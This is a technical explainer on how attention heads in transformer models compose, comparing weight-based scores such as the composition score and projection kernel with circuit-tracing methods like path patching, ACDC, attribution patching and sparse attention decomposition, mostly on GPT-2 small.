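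For two matrices $A$ and $B$, the products $AB$ and $BA$ have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the same nonzero eigenvalues. This is useful because one order may give a huge matrix and the other a tiny one. The library applied the same swap to the Frobenius norm, but the norm depends on the singular values and not on the eigenvalues, and the swap can change those. For example, let

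$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both products have trace 0 and no nonzero eigenvalues. But $AB$ is the zero matrix, so its norm is 0, while $BA$ equals $A$ and has norm 1.

For K-composition from head 1 to head 2, the researchers wanted the first of these norms, but the library computed one of the other two:

$$\begin{aligned}
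\text{intended:}\quad & \|(W_Q^2)^T\, W_K^2\, W_O^1\, W_V^1\|_F \\
\text{computed:}\quad & \|W_K^2\, W_O^1\, W_V^1\, (W_Q^2)^T\|_F \quad\text{or}\quad \|W_V^1\, (W_Q^2)^T\, W_K^2\, W_O^1\|_F.
\end{aligned}$$

All three contain $W_K^2 W_O^1$, the link from the earlier head's output to the later head's keys. The faulty versions also put $W_V^1$ next to $(W_Q^2)^T$, so they are large only if the later head's queries also read the same directions as the earlier head's values.

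An induction head meets this condition because its queries and the previous-token head's values both read token identity. In the toy version with a token block and a predecessor block, the correct K-composition score is 0.5, and the faulty calculation also gives 0.5. If another later head reads the same marks through its keys but builds its queries from a block that holds positions, the correct score is still 0.5, but the faulty calculation gives 0.

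The bug therefore kept the induction heads' links and filtered out most others, making the model look simpler than it was. The corrected diagram mainly adds a link from a second first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens, to two of the induction heads. Elhage and colleagues also wrote that most heads compose much less than random matrices would, but that remark accompanied the faulty scores, so it is not good evidence about the correct ones.

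There is a correct version of the shortcut. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix $M$ is the trace of $M^TM$, and inside a trace it is legitimate to move a factor from one end of the product to the other. With $X = W_K^2 W_O^1$, Wang uses this to write the squared norm for K-composition as

$$\|RW\|_F^2 = \text{tr}\big(X^T\, [W_Q^2 (W_Q^2)^T]\; X\; [W_V^1 (W_V^1)^T]\big).$$

Every matrix in this trace is 64 × 64 in GPT-2 small, and the result is exact. Scoring all head pairs in the model for all three kinds of composition took 0.1 seconds on one graphics card.

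### Does the score find known links?

The score finds the best-known link in GPT-2 small. Among all earlier heads, the previous-token head L4H11 has the highest K-composition score into each of the five induction heads that Wang tested. Results were less encouraging in a two-layer attention-only model that Yamagiwa and colleagues studied. Two previous-token heads seem to feed that model's main induction head, but the K-composition score was large for one and small for the other. Many pairs with no known connection also had fairly large scores.

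The noise was worse in GPT-2 small. Many of the top 20 links of each kind involved early heads with no known role, and high-scoring links often joined heads in distant layers, such as V-composition from layer 1 to layer 11. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs by score and checked whether the pairs near the top contained heads with a known role in the IOI task or a related one. They measured this with the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Since 36 of the 144 heads had such a role, a random ranking should get about 0.25. Ranking by composition score got 0.35 for K-composition, 0.23 for Q-composition and 0.22 for V-composition.

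A cruder version of the score did better on average. It uses only the later head's $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$ for the reading side and only the earlier head's $W_O$ for the writing side.

| Model | Composition score, average | Cruder version, average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.265 | 0.303 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.141 | 0.224 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.190 | 0.222 |

These figures are some evidence against Wang's argument for using the full QK and OV matrices. The cruder version ranked the known heads higher in all three models, even though it gives weight to key directions that no query uses. Using the full matrices may exaggerate a few dominant directions, which could hurt the ranking more than removing unused directions helps it.

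The test is indirect, though. A measure scores well by picking out heads that researchers have already labelled, mostly from one task, and the test doesn't check whether the two heads in a pair communicate. A real link between two unstudied heads counts as a mistake. All three models have fewer than a billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how noisy the score is in the largest models. Yamagiwa and colleagues' own measure, the projection kernel, ignores the gains and compares only the subspaces the heads use.

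### What the score leaves out

The formula describes two heads connected only by a plain sum. Trained models differ from this in several ways, and each affects the score differently.

Before computing the score, one can absorb two parts of layer normalization into the reader's weights, namely subtracting the vector's mean and multiplying each entry by a learned scale. The division by the vector's standard deviation is left out. Without this step, the score gives the wrong weight to any direction that the model amplifies or shrinks just before reading.

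The earlier head's weights also need an adjustment. Later heads can't receive a write that adds the same amount to all 768 numbers, because subtracting the mean removes it. If a quarter of the earlier head's squared weight goes into such writes, leaving them in the denominator makes all of that head's scores 13% too low. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that simplifying the weights before scoring changed the composition score substantially, so scores from studies that prepared the weights differently may not be comparable.

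The division by the spread depends on the text, so no fixed matrix can account for it. Its size also differs between layers. Elhage and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to compare paths through different sets of layers, and the uncertainty grows with each link in a chain.

With rotary position encoding, the later head's QK matrix at a distance of $\Delta$ tokens is $W_Q^T\,\text{Rot}_\Delta\,W_K$, where $\text{Rot}_\Delta$ is the rotation for that distance. A pair of heads so has separate K- and Q-composition scores for each distance, but only one V-composition score.

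For example, take a head of size 2 whose queries use only their first number. The first number of each key reads an earlier head's mark, and the second reads something unrelated. If the earlier head writes only that mark, the K-composition score is 1 with no rotation. It falls to 0.5 when the distance rotates the key by 60 degrees and to 0 at 90 degrees, where the query is multiplied only by the unrelated number. Larger heads have many such pairs of numbers, which rotate at different speeds. A score from the plain QK matrix corresponds to a distance of zero, where the head attends to its own position. Wang's formula for pairs of heads contains no rotation, although three of his seven models, the Pythia models, use rotary encoding. The problem doesn't arise for Elhage and colleagues, because their models don't rotate queries and keys.

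Many recent models save memory by having several heads share key and value matrices, a design called grouped-query attention. An earlier head that writes into the keys of one such head writes into the keys of the whole group. The heads still have their own $W_Q$, so their K-composition scores can differ, but the scores are not independent evidence of several links. Measures that use $W_K$ or $W_V$ alone give every head in the group the same result. Yamagiwa and colleagues left Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct out of their ranking of heads that receive many links because this sharing produced so many ties.

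The score also misses indirect links through MLP blocks, which are nonlinear and so can't be multiplied out in advance. An MLP block may also erase the earlier head's output before the later head reads it, without lowering the score.

Wang estimated how much individual MLP neurons contribute to induction in GPT-2 small. He scored every neuron's output against the queries, keys and values of the five induction heads, then replaced the activity of the highest-scoring neurons with an average. He measured the effect on how much better the model predicts a block of random tokens the second time it sees the block. Replacing the top 100 neurons removed less than 1% of this improvement. Replacing the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, removed 19.5%, whereas random sets of the same size typically removed 0.1%, so the neurons do contribute, but the contribution is spread across many of them. Four of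 the five induction heads were among the three heads in their layer with the weakest input from neurons, so omitting MLP blocks from the composition score probably causes less error for induction than for other tasks.

Finally, two heads with a high score may never be active at the same position. Wang describes his scores as measuring "potential connectivity, not traffic". For example, an earlier head might write only at full stops, while a later head attends only to names. Their V-composition score could be 0.5, but the later head would never move anything that the earlier one wrote. Attention patterns depend on the text, so you can't tell from the weights of the two matrices alone whether this happens.

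## Finer measures from the weights: channels, subspaces and whole-model maps

The composition score summarizes two whole heads in one number. If the heads communicate through only one of the earlier head's 64 directions, the score mostly reflects the other 63. Newer measures score each direction separately, or compare a pair of heads with what is normal for similar pairs.

### Scoring one channel at a time

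*Talking Heads* started from links that earlier work had found in the IOI circuit. Ordinary composition scores didn't reliably rate heads known to interact higher than random heads. The paper therefore used the singular value decomposition to split each head into 64 parts, one for each channel, and scored each part as if it were a separate head.

This helps because the score of a whole head is an average over its parts. If part $l$ of the earlier head has a share $q_l$ of that head's squared weight, and its own score with the later head is $C_l$, then

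$$C^2 = \sum_l q_l\, C_l^2.$$

A part with a small share can therefore barely raise the total. The narrow channel described earlier scores 1 on its own, but it has only 0.1% of the squared weight, so the whole head scores 0.032, which is below chance.

In GPT-2 small, one part of the S-inhibition head L8H6 scored 5 standard deviations above the average of that head's parts for Q-composition with the name mover L9H9. The other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant part each, though it was usually not the part with the largest gain. In L7H9, for example, six other parts had larger gains. The duplicate-token head L3H0 had two dominant parts for V-composition with the S-inhibition heads. The directions of these two parts separated repeated tokens from the rest quite well on random tokens with some repeats inserted.

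To test whether the model uses these channels, the researchers set the gain of a single part to zero and ran the model on IOI sentences. They measured how much more L9H9 attended to the correct name than to the first mention of the repeated one. Removing the top-scoring part from one S-inhibition head usually lowered this difference by 7 to 14%, but removing it from L7H3 had little effect.

These drops are small, but the other three S-inhibition heads were still intact. The researchers also did the reverse, keeping only one part of each S-inhibition head. The difference in attention fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the top-scoring parts, and to 0.04 when they kept the parts with the largest gain. The composition score is a better guide than gain to which part matters here, although keeping only the top-scoring parts still lost more than half of the effect.

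Another experiment tested what one of these channels carries. The researchers replaced the whole output of L8H10 with a vector along the output direction of its dominant part, so that what L8H10 attended to could not affect the result. Scaling this vector one way turned L9H9's attention away from the first name, and scaling it the other way turned it away from the second, whichever name was repeated. The channel therefore carries a position, which agrees with the earlier path-patching results for these heads.

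*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* warned that changing activations within a small subspace can give misleading results. *Talking Heads* therefore also tested the inhibition channel by copying its values between pairs of nearly identical sentences. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference, leaving the model almost indifferent between the names on average, and the model switched to the other name 35% of the time. A direction that the earlier paper had optimised directly for this purpose removed 111.5% of the difference and switched 45.1% of the answers.

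The channel also works outside the IOI task. The researchers gave the model a list of objects, then repeated all but one in a different order, and the model had to name the missing one. They set three parts of the S-inhibition heads to values chosen for the position of the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unmodified model with four. This intervention requires knowing where the answer is, so it isn't a practical fix, but it suggests that the model has a way to point to items in a list and doesn't use it well. With nine or ten objects, the regions of the three-dimensional space that correspond to each item became small and fragmented.

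### Finding new links

The researchers relied heavily on what was already known about GPT-2 small. To test whether the method works without that knowledge, they took the dominant part of L7H9 and looked for heads with high scores into or out of it. Many of the heads that stood out belonged to the IOI circuit, although the researchers judged this by eye.

They then looked for unknown heads that feed the queries of L9H9. L8H3 scored highest, and no earlier study had connected it to L9H9. L8H3 attends to words that could plausibly continue the sentence. After "I am eating", it put about 35% of its attention on an earlier noun if the noun was something people eat, and about 5% otherwise. Adding the output direction of its dominant part to the residual stream raised L9H9's attention to the token L8H3 had attended to, but only from 9% to 12% on average, and not in every example. The weights were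 useful for finding a head worth studying, but its high score didn't mean a large or consistent effect.

### Why token matching needs many directions

The researchers used the method on only one K-composition link, from the previous-token head L4H11 to the induction head L5H5, and found no dominant part in it. There is a simple reason to expect this, although they didn't test it.

With only one direction, the later head's score is the product of one number from the query and one from the key. Suppose tokens A, B and C have the numbers 1, 2 and 3. A query from A then gives scores of 1, 2 and 3, and a query from B gives 2, 4 and 6. C scores highest for every query, so the head cannot match A with A or B with B.

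An induction head needs to match thousands of different tokens, which is much easier if the link uses many directions, whereas choosing between a first and a second name takes only one number. In principle, two directions are enough to match every token, because tokens placed around a circle each have their highest score with themselves. But with 50,257 tokens on one circle, neighbouring tokens would have almost identical scores, and telling them apart would take enormous weights.

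### Counting shared directions

Yamagiwa and colleagues take the opposite approach to dominant gains. Their projection kernel ignores the gains and keeps all 64 directions together, rather than scoring each part of a head separately. It measures how much the directions an earlier head can write to overlap with those a later head can read.

The calculation starts with the closest pair of directions, one from each head. It then finds the next closest pair, perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on until it has 64 pairs. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two directions in pair $i$, the measure is

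$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i.$$

The measure is 0 for two heads with no overlap and 64 for two with identical subspaces. If every direction is either fully shared or perpendicular to all the others, the measure equals the number of shared directions.

Take two heads of size 2 in a stream of eight numbers. The earlier head writes to the first and second numbers, and the later head reads the second and third, so they share one direction, the second number.

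| Gain on the shared direction | Gain on the other direction | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 1 |

By chance, the composition score would be about 0.35 and the projection kernel 0.5. The projection kernel gives the same value in both cases, even though their composition scores are at opposite extremes. The projection kernel is therefore better for finding narrow channels with low gain, but it also gives full weight to directions that carry almost nothing.

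In GPT-2 small, the chance level is $64^2/768$, or about 5.3, because there are 64 × 64 ways to pair one direction from each head, and each pair's squared cosine averages 1/768. For random subspaces, the standard deviation is only about 0.11. Two heads that share one direction exactly and are otherwise random would reach about 6.2, nearly eight standard deviations above chance. But Yamagiwa and colleagues caution against using this as a significance test, because trained heads vary more than random ones even for kinds of pairs where they expect no special relationship.

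The projection kernel was high for both previous-token heads feeding the main induction head in the two-layer model, where the composition score picked up only one of them. The kernel also did better in a test on GPT-2 small, which measured how well it ranked pairs so that heads with known roles came near the top. A random ranking would get about 0.25 on this test.

| Measure | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition | Average |
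|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.451 | 0.446 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.352 | 0.227 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Linear CKA | 0.323 | 0.337 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.269 | 0.328 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

The last two are general measures of how similar two matrices are. For V-composition, both did much better than the projection kernel, which was only slightly better than random. The projection kernel's average was also higher than the composition score's in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190), but it did worse than the composition score for V-composition in Qwen2.

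The projection kernel still misses some links known from interventions. For example, it gives low values to the links from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of the S-inhibition heads.

Over all pairs in GPT-2 small, the two measures agree well, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of this fall comes from excluding the pairs outside the top 3% on both measures. But researchers usually look only at the top pairs, so the choice of measure largely determines which links they study.

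### A hub that moves nothing

The projection kernel highlighted L4H7, a head in GPT-2 small that earlier work on circuits had mostly ignored. Many earlier heads had their highest V-composition value with L4H7, and many later heads had their highest K-composition value with it. It looks like a hub that collects information from earlier heads and passes it to later ones.

Yamagiwa and colleagues then checked L4H7's attention pattern and found that each position attends almost entirely to itself. The pattern $A^1$ is therefore close to the identity matrix, and the virtual head that L4H7 forms with any later head has nearly the same pattern as the later head alone, $A^2A^1 \approx A^2$. L4H7 may change the form of the information at a position, but it moves hardly any between positions.

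It's unclear how much the model depends on this, because later heads can read the earlier heads' output directly from the residual stream, with or without L4H7. Yamagiwa and colleagues say more work is needed to separate L4H7's contribution from what the stream already carries.

### Comparing every pair

Wang scored all pairs of heads in seven models, and all links to and from MLP neurons and the embedding matrices. For this map, he used the ordinary composition score but changed the standard for judging it. One of his comparisons is with chance, where scores more than two standard deviations from the mean again count as high or low.

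| Model | K-composition: high / low | Q-composition: high / low | V-composition: high / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| Pythia-160m | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

In every model, V-composition is the only kind with more scores below chance than above it, so the values of later heads tend to overlap less than chance with the directions that earlier heads write to. Wang leaves the reason open. Low overlap might let a head copy one kind of information without copying everything else in the residual stream.

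Wang also followed these scores through the training of two Pythia models. In Pythia-160m, they changed as follows.

| Training step | K-composition: high / low | V-composition: high / low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% / 2% | 3% / 2% |
| 1,000 | 61% / 0% | 15% / 7% |
| 4,000 | 48% / 17% | 22% / 45% |
| 143,000 | 50% / 27% | 21% / 63% |

High scores appear early in training, and low scores appear later. The change was even clearer in Pythia-2.8B, where 56% of V-composition pairs scored high at step 1,000 and none scored low. By the end of training, 27% scored high and 50% low. When most pairs score above chance and almost none below, a simpler explanation is that the heads all use a few of the same directions, so the early rise probably doesn't mean that thousands of specific links have formed.

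### Comparing similar pairs

To decide which links to include in the map of heads, Wang compared each pair's score only with the scores of other pairs with the same kind of composition and the same distance in layers. He measured how far the score was from the group's median, relative to the group's typical distance from it, because a few very high scores can distort a mean and standard deviation.

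For example, suppose a group has the scores 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.30. The last score raises the standard deviation to about 0.10, so it is only 2 standard deviations above the mean. The median is 0.05, and the median distance from it is 0.01. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 gives a unit comparable to a standard deviation in a bell curve, and the last score is about 17 of these units above the median. Using ordinary means and standard deviations would have removed 61% of the links from Wang's map.

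Of the 28,512 possible links between heads in GPT-2 small, counting K-, Q- and V-composition separately, 1,051 passed this test. Wang set the threshold so that no more than about 5% of the selected links should be false discoveries, meaning links whose scores are no more unusual than one would expect from the rest of their group. The test doesn't show whether the model uses the other 95% of the selected links.

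The share of pairs with at least one selected link rose with distance, from 6.4% for heads in neighbouring layers to 12.5% for heads eleven layers apart. Wang interprets this as communication between distant layers. Yamagiwa and colleagues thought the distant links among the top composition scores made the flow of information harder to follow. Wang's comparison within each distance rules out one simple source of error, but removing individual long links from a running model would be a better test.

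The map also recovers the known K-composition links from L4H11 to the induction heads. The method wasn't designed to find induction, so this is good evidence that at least some of the map's strongest links are real.

### Removing a group of linked heads

Wang then used a standard algorithm to divide the map into communities, which are groups of heads with more links among themselves than expected from their total number of links. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads, two of the three name movers, and L4H11.

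To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Copying lowered the model's average loss from about 12.6 on the first 128 tokens to 0.2 on the repeated ones. He then replaced the output of selected heads with an average and measured how much of this improvement disappeared.

| Heads removed | Number of heads | Copying lost |
|---|---|---|
| The induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
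| L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% |
| The rest of the community | 24 | 13.5% |
| L4H11 and the rest, but not the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% |
| The whole community | 30 | 94.7% |
| Random heads from the same layers (median) | 30 | 1.9% |

Removing L4H11 alone has almost no effect, even though it has the strongest K-composition link to every induction head. But when the other 24 heads have already been removed, removing L4H11 too raises the loss of copying from 13.5% to 72.9%. Other heads in the community can evidently compensate when only L4H11 is missing. A high composition score is therefore a poor predictor of how much damage removing a head will do.

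The effect of the 24 heads alone is hard to interpret, because one of the five random sets used for comparison removed 36.1% of copying. Random sets are also an easy comparison for the full 30, because they contain few induction heads and Wang chose this community because it contained them. The result for the 25 heads left after excluding the induction heads is more convincing, since removing them eliminated 72.9% of copying, against a median of 2.8% for random sets. The community also affects more than copying, since removing it increased the loss on ordinary text by 0.51, which reduces the probability of the correct token by a factor of about 1.7 on geometric average.

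The results for GPT-2 medium were similar. Its five strongest induction heads accounted for only 4.7% of copying, while a community of 47 heads accounted for 93.4% and random sets of heads accounted for 2%. The evidence from the other models is weaker. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing random sets of heads destroyed at least 63.5% of copying. In Pythia-2.8B, the community included 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, which is too many to tell us much about which heads matter.

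Wang also looked for residual-stream directions that are important to many heads at once. He summed each direction's scores with every head's reading and writing matrices, took the ten strongest directions, and chose the two most closely tied to position rather than token identity. Deleting these two at every layer removed 82 to 96% of copying in six models. This is consistent with previous-token heads no longer being able to find the previous token, but the experiment doesn't isolate that step.

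The deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text, by 1.6 in GPT-2 small and by 8.6 in Pythia-6.9B. A rise of 8.6 means the correct token's probability fell by a factor of more than 5,000. Almost any ability would suffer in a model damaged that badly, so the results for the Pythia models are not good evidence that these directions are specific to induction.

### Does the whole-matrix score work in trained models?

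Wang recovered a known circuit from whole-matrix scores, which seems to contradict the finding in *Talking Heads* that the same scores were noisy and hard to interpret in the same model. Part of the difference is that *Talking Heads* compared raw scores, while Wang allowed for each head pair's own spread and compared similar pairs.

The studies also tested different links. Wang's clearest success is the K-composition link from L4H11 to the induction heads, and *Talking Heads* found no dominant part in that link. A link spread over many directions can raise the score of the whole matrix. The links that *Talking Heads* found hard to detect were mainly Q- and V-composition links that use one or two directions, which an average over all directions should miss. The detection tests by Yamagiwa and colleagues fit this explanation. In GPT-2 small, the composition score did better than random for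 K-composition but slightly worse than random for Q- and V-composition.

The whole-matrix score can find broad links in a trained model, especially with a suitable comparison group. It isn't reliable for narrow links, even when standardized. A low score is weak evidence that two heads don't communicate unless one has also scored their parts.

### A narrow K-composition link

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, describe a K-composition link that works mainly through one direction, so K-composition does not always need many. They studied why language models that answer a multiple-choice question correctly can switch to a wrong answer after reading a persuasive passage. They tested models from the Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families.

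In each model, a few heads in the middle layers had most of the effect on the answer. In Llama-3, the most important was L17H24, which attends from the end of the prompt to one of the four options and copies that option's identity. Sun and colleagues looked for the single pair of directions, one for the query and one for the key, that best reproduced this head's attention scores. An option's score is then approximately its value along the key direction times a number that is the same for all four options.

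Suppose this common number is 2, the correct option has a value of 1.5, a wrong option has 0.5 and the other two have 0. The scores are 3, 1, 0 and 0, so the correct option gets 81% of the attention. If the persuasive passage raises the wrong option's value to 2.5, its score becomes 5 and it gets 87%, while the correct option falls to 12%. The option with the largest value always gets the most attention, which is useless for matching tokens but well suited to choosing from a short list.

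Earlier heads write this value at the options, where it enters the later head's keys. They attend mainly to keywords in the persuasive passage, such as the name of the wrong answer, and to nearby punctuation.

Several interventions support this account. Restoring only L17H24's original attention pattern raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 points for restoring its whole output. Changing an option's value along the key direction made the models choose that option more or less often. When Sun and colleagues changed the earlier layers but held the later heads' attention fixed, most of the effect on the answer disappeared, as expected if the link works through K-composition.

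They also used the weights to compare the main output directions of the earlier heads with the direction that the later heads read. The results agreed with the interventions, which usually had their largest effects several layers before the decision. Heads in those layers were more closely aligned with the direction the later heads read than heads in the layers just before the decision.

This method needs more than the weights, because Sun and colleagues had to run the models on many questions to find the direction, but they also learned what the channel is for. The method also partly avoids a problem with rotary position encoding. *Talking Heads* could not compute K- and Q-composition scores for models that use this encoding. Sun and colleagues found that removing the rotation left the later heads' attention largely unchanged, so a fixed direction is a reasonable approximation here.

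Training a small correction to the later heads' key matrices, using only two directions per head, raised accuracy on persuasive prompts by 12 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model. At least 95% of the answers that had been correct without persuasion stayed the same. All of this evidence comes from tasks with four fixed options, and a model may not use the same link in free-form writing, where there is no list of options.

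## Tracing composed pairs in a running model

The weights of two heads show whether one could pass information to the other, but researchers have to run the model on actual text to see whether this happens. They test it either by changing what the earlier head sends to the later one or by splitting up what the later head received.

### Path patching for one pair

Path patching, which uncovered the links in the name-task circuit, works as follows for a single pair of heads.

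1. Choose two inputs that differ in the information the link might carry. Wang and colleagues paired each sentence about John and Mary with one that had the same structure but three unrelated names.
2. Run the model on both inputs and save what the earlier head writes, $D$ on the original and $D'$ on the other.
3. Run the original input again. When the later head computes its key at the chosen source, give it $x_{\text{src}} - D + D'$ in place of $x_{\text{src}}$. Leave its queries and values alone, along with the inputs of every other head.
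4. Let the later layers respond normally to whatever the later head now writes.
5. Measure the change in the later head's attention and in the model's output, and average over many pairs of inputs.

Making the replacement in the key at the source tests for K-composition. Making it in the query at the destination tests for Q-composition, and making it in the value at the source tests for V-composition.

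In the example above, a score of 7.5 split into four terms, and the earlier head wrote 1 at the destination and 3 at the source. Suppose that on the second input it writes 0 at the destination and 1 at the source.

| Later head's input that changes | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 0 |
| Key | 2.5 | −5 |
| Query | 8 | +0.5 |
| Key and query | 4 | −3.5 |
| Value | 7.5 | 0 |

Changing the key and query separately shifts the score by a total of −4.5, but changing them together shifts it by −3.5. The difference comes from the both-sides term, which depends on both writes. Changing the value does not change the score, only what the later head moves.

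Wang and colleagues applied this separation to the S-inhibition heads. Patching earlier heads' contributions to the values had the largest effect, patching those to the keys had a smaller effect, and patching those to the queries had no significant direct effect.

A patch can also replace a head's whole query, key or value. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes such patches in a model that reads images as well as text, where groups of four heads share their keys. Changing the shared keys would affect all four heads, so the method recomputes attention scores only for the head being patched. For a value patch, it keeps that head's attention weights and changes only the values they multiply. These patches show whether the query, key or value matters, but not which earlier head supplied the information.

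### Choosing the replacement

The second input determines what a patch can detect. If both sentences contain a repeated name, a link that carries only the information that some name is repeated will carry the same signal in both, so patching it changes nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore used sentences with three different names.

An input that differs too much causes the opposite problem. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) compares two replacements for a number in prompts given to GPT-2 small, a different number and the original number's vector with random noise added. Adding noise implicated more heads. A noisy vector may not represent a number at all, so it can disrupt heads that only help the model recognise that a number should follow. Using a different number ruled out heads including L5H6 and L6H1.

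Setting a head's output to zero carries the same risk, because later heads may depend on its average output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they tried it.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) copies the outputs of selected heads from one prompt into another to restore the correct answer, and uses two controls to check what this patch transfers. The first control copies from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens, so any remaining benefit can't depend on the particular tokens. The second patches an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit, at the same positions. The paper attributes the effect to the circuit only if the original patch outperforms both controls.

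### Searching all the links

GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible links between heads, counting queries, keys and values separately. Adding the links to and from the embedding, the MLP blocks and the output brings the total to 32,491. Testing them individually takes one run of the model per link for each pair of inputs.

ACDC automates this search. It works backwards from the output, removing one link at a time and measuring how much the model's predictions change. It leaves the link out if the change is below a threshold and restores it otherwise.

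ACDC's result depends on the order of its tests. If two heads send the same information, removing the first one tested does little, so ACDC drops it. Removing the second then does a lot of damage, so ACDC keeps it. In the opposite order, it would keep the other head. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) shuffled the order of the heads within each layer and ran ACDC repeatedly on the name task with the same threshold. The circuits had 353 links on average, but only 174 appeared in all of them.

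Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates every link's effect from gradients. A gradient shows how quickly the output would change if one changed an activation slightly. For a link from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$(a_u' - a_u)^T\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v},$$

where $a_u$ and $a_u'$ are what $u$ writes on the two inputs, $x_v$ is the input through which $v$ reads, and $L$ is the measure of performance on the original input. If $x_v$ is the input to a head's keys, this estimates the effect of K-composition. Two forward passes and one backward pass cover all the links. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), exhaustive patching needs a pass for each of roughly 10,000 links in GPT-2 small, a count that matches the model if each head's three inputs count as one.

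The gradient estimate assumes the output changes linearly. Suppose a later head splits its attention between two sources with scores of 8 and 0, so the first gets 99.97%. If patching the earlier head lowers the first score to 0, that share falls to 50%. But the softmax is almost flat at a score of 8, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.27 percentage points, nearly 200 times too small.

The problem affects K- and Q-composition most directly, because they work through the softmax. Their links look unimportant precisely when a head attends firmly to the right token. V-composition changes a head's output linearly while the attention weights stay the same, so the estimate is exact up to the head's output, though later layers can still introduce errors.

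A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradients at several points between the two inputs. In the example, averaging the gradients at scores of 7, 5, 3 and 1 gives a predicted fall of 49.9 points, close to the true 49.97. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this correction for cases where the gradient is near zero. EAP-IG needs more passes than a single gradient does, but far fewer than patching each link.

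Other corrections target particular errors. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists a bias from the softmax among the known failures. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) describes measuring some effects exactly and using the errors found to adjust the remaining estimates. The paper also cautions that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee that a circuit built from them will behave like the model.

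### Sparse attention decomposition

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, trace links between heads using only one run on one prompt. Most earlier heads write at least a little into the directions a later head reads, so the method tries to separate the contributions that matter from this background.

It uses the singular value decomposition of the later head's QK matrix, which has up to 64 channels in GPT-2 small. Each channel has a query direction $u_k$, a key direction $v_k$ and a gain $\sigma_k$, and the score is the sum of their contributions:

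$$\text{score} = \sum_k (x_{\text{dst}}^T u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^T x_{\text{src}}).$$

Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. For example, if the terms are 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, they discard the last four, which add up to −1. The two remaining terms add up to 15, close to the full score of 14.

Typically 20 or fewer channels remained, and often only two or three. The same was true on ordinary text. The previous-token head L4H11 mainly used one channel, and the S-inhibition head L8H6 used about six. The duplicate-token head L3H0 used many, as expected for a head that must match any token with itself. The relevant channels weren't simply those with the largest gains, and each of these three heads used different ones when it wasn't attending strongly to a single token. Choosing the channels therefore requires a prompt as well as the weights.

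The next step is to find which earlier heads wrote along these directions. A head's write at the destination along the query directions is its contribution through Q-composition, and its write at the source along the key directions is its contribution through K-composition. Franco and Crovella keep the smallest set of heads that supplies 70% of the total, then repeat the procedure for each of those heads. They trace a head only when it puts more than half of its attention on one source. The method explains attention scores, so it doesn't trace V-composition.

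They ran it on 256 name-task prompts, starting from the three name movers. The most frequent links connected 21 heads, 11 of which (52%) were in the known circuit. Those 11 are 69% of the 16 circuit heads that a trace from the name movers could reach. The other 10 are not necessarily mistakes. A fuller version of the trace includes L2H8, for instance, which attends to the verb and feeds both L4H11 and L8H6. It also shows heads writing at the correct name early in the model, a route that Wang and colleagues had not examined.

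The tracing failed without the decomposition. When Franco and Crovella used each earlier head's whole contribution to the score, many heads seemed important to the name movers L9H9 and L10H0, and the known S-inhibition heads didn't stand out. When they used only the selected channels, L8H6 stood out for both name movers, and L7H3 and L7H9 also stood out for L9H9. A complete trace without the decomposition missed most of the known heads and almost all the contributions at source positions.

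To test the links, they subtracted an earlier head's contribution along the selected directions, either from the head's output, where the change can affect every later component, or from the input of only one later head. The length of the residual vector typically changed by less than 1%, but removing almost any of the tested links lowered the logit difference, and doubling the contribution raised it. Among the exceptions, removing some contributions from the input of L9H6 lowered its attention score but improved the model's answers.

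Franco and Crovella think their rule for discarding terms may be too permissive. They also leave out MLP blocks and negative contributions, although negative terms help determine when a head does not attend to a token.

A later method by Franco and colleagues is stricter. It separately estimates how each earlier component's write along each channel affects the attention weight after the softmax, so a contribution that raises every source's score equally has an estimated effect of zero. The method removes contributions in order of importance until the attention weight falls below a threshold, and it treats the removed contributions as the links.

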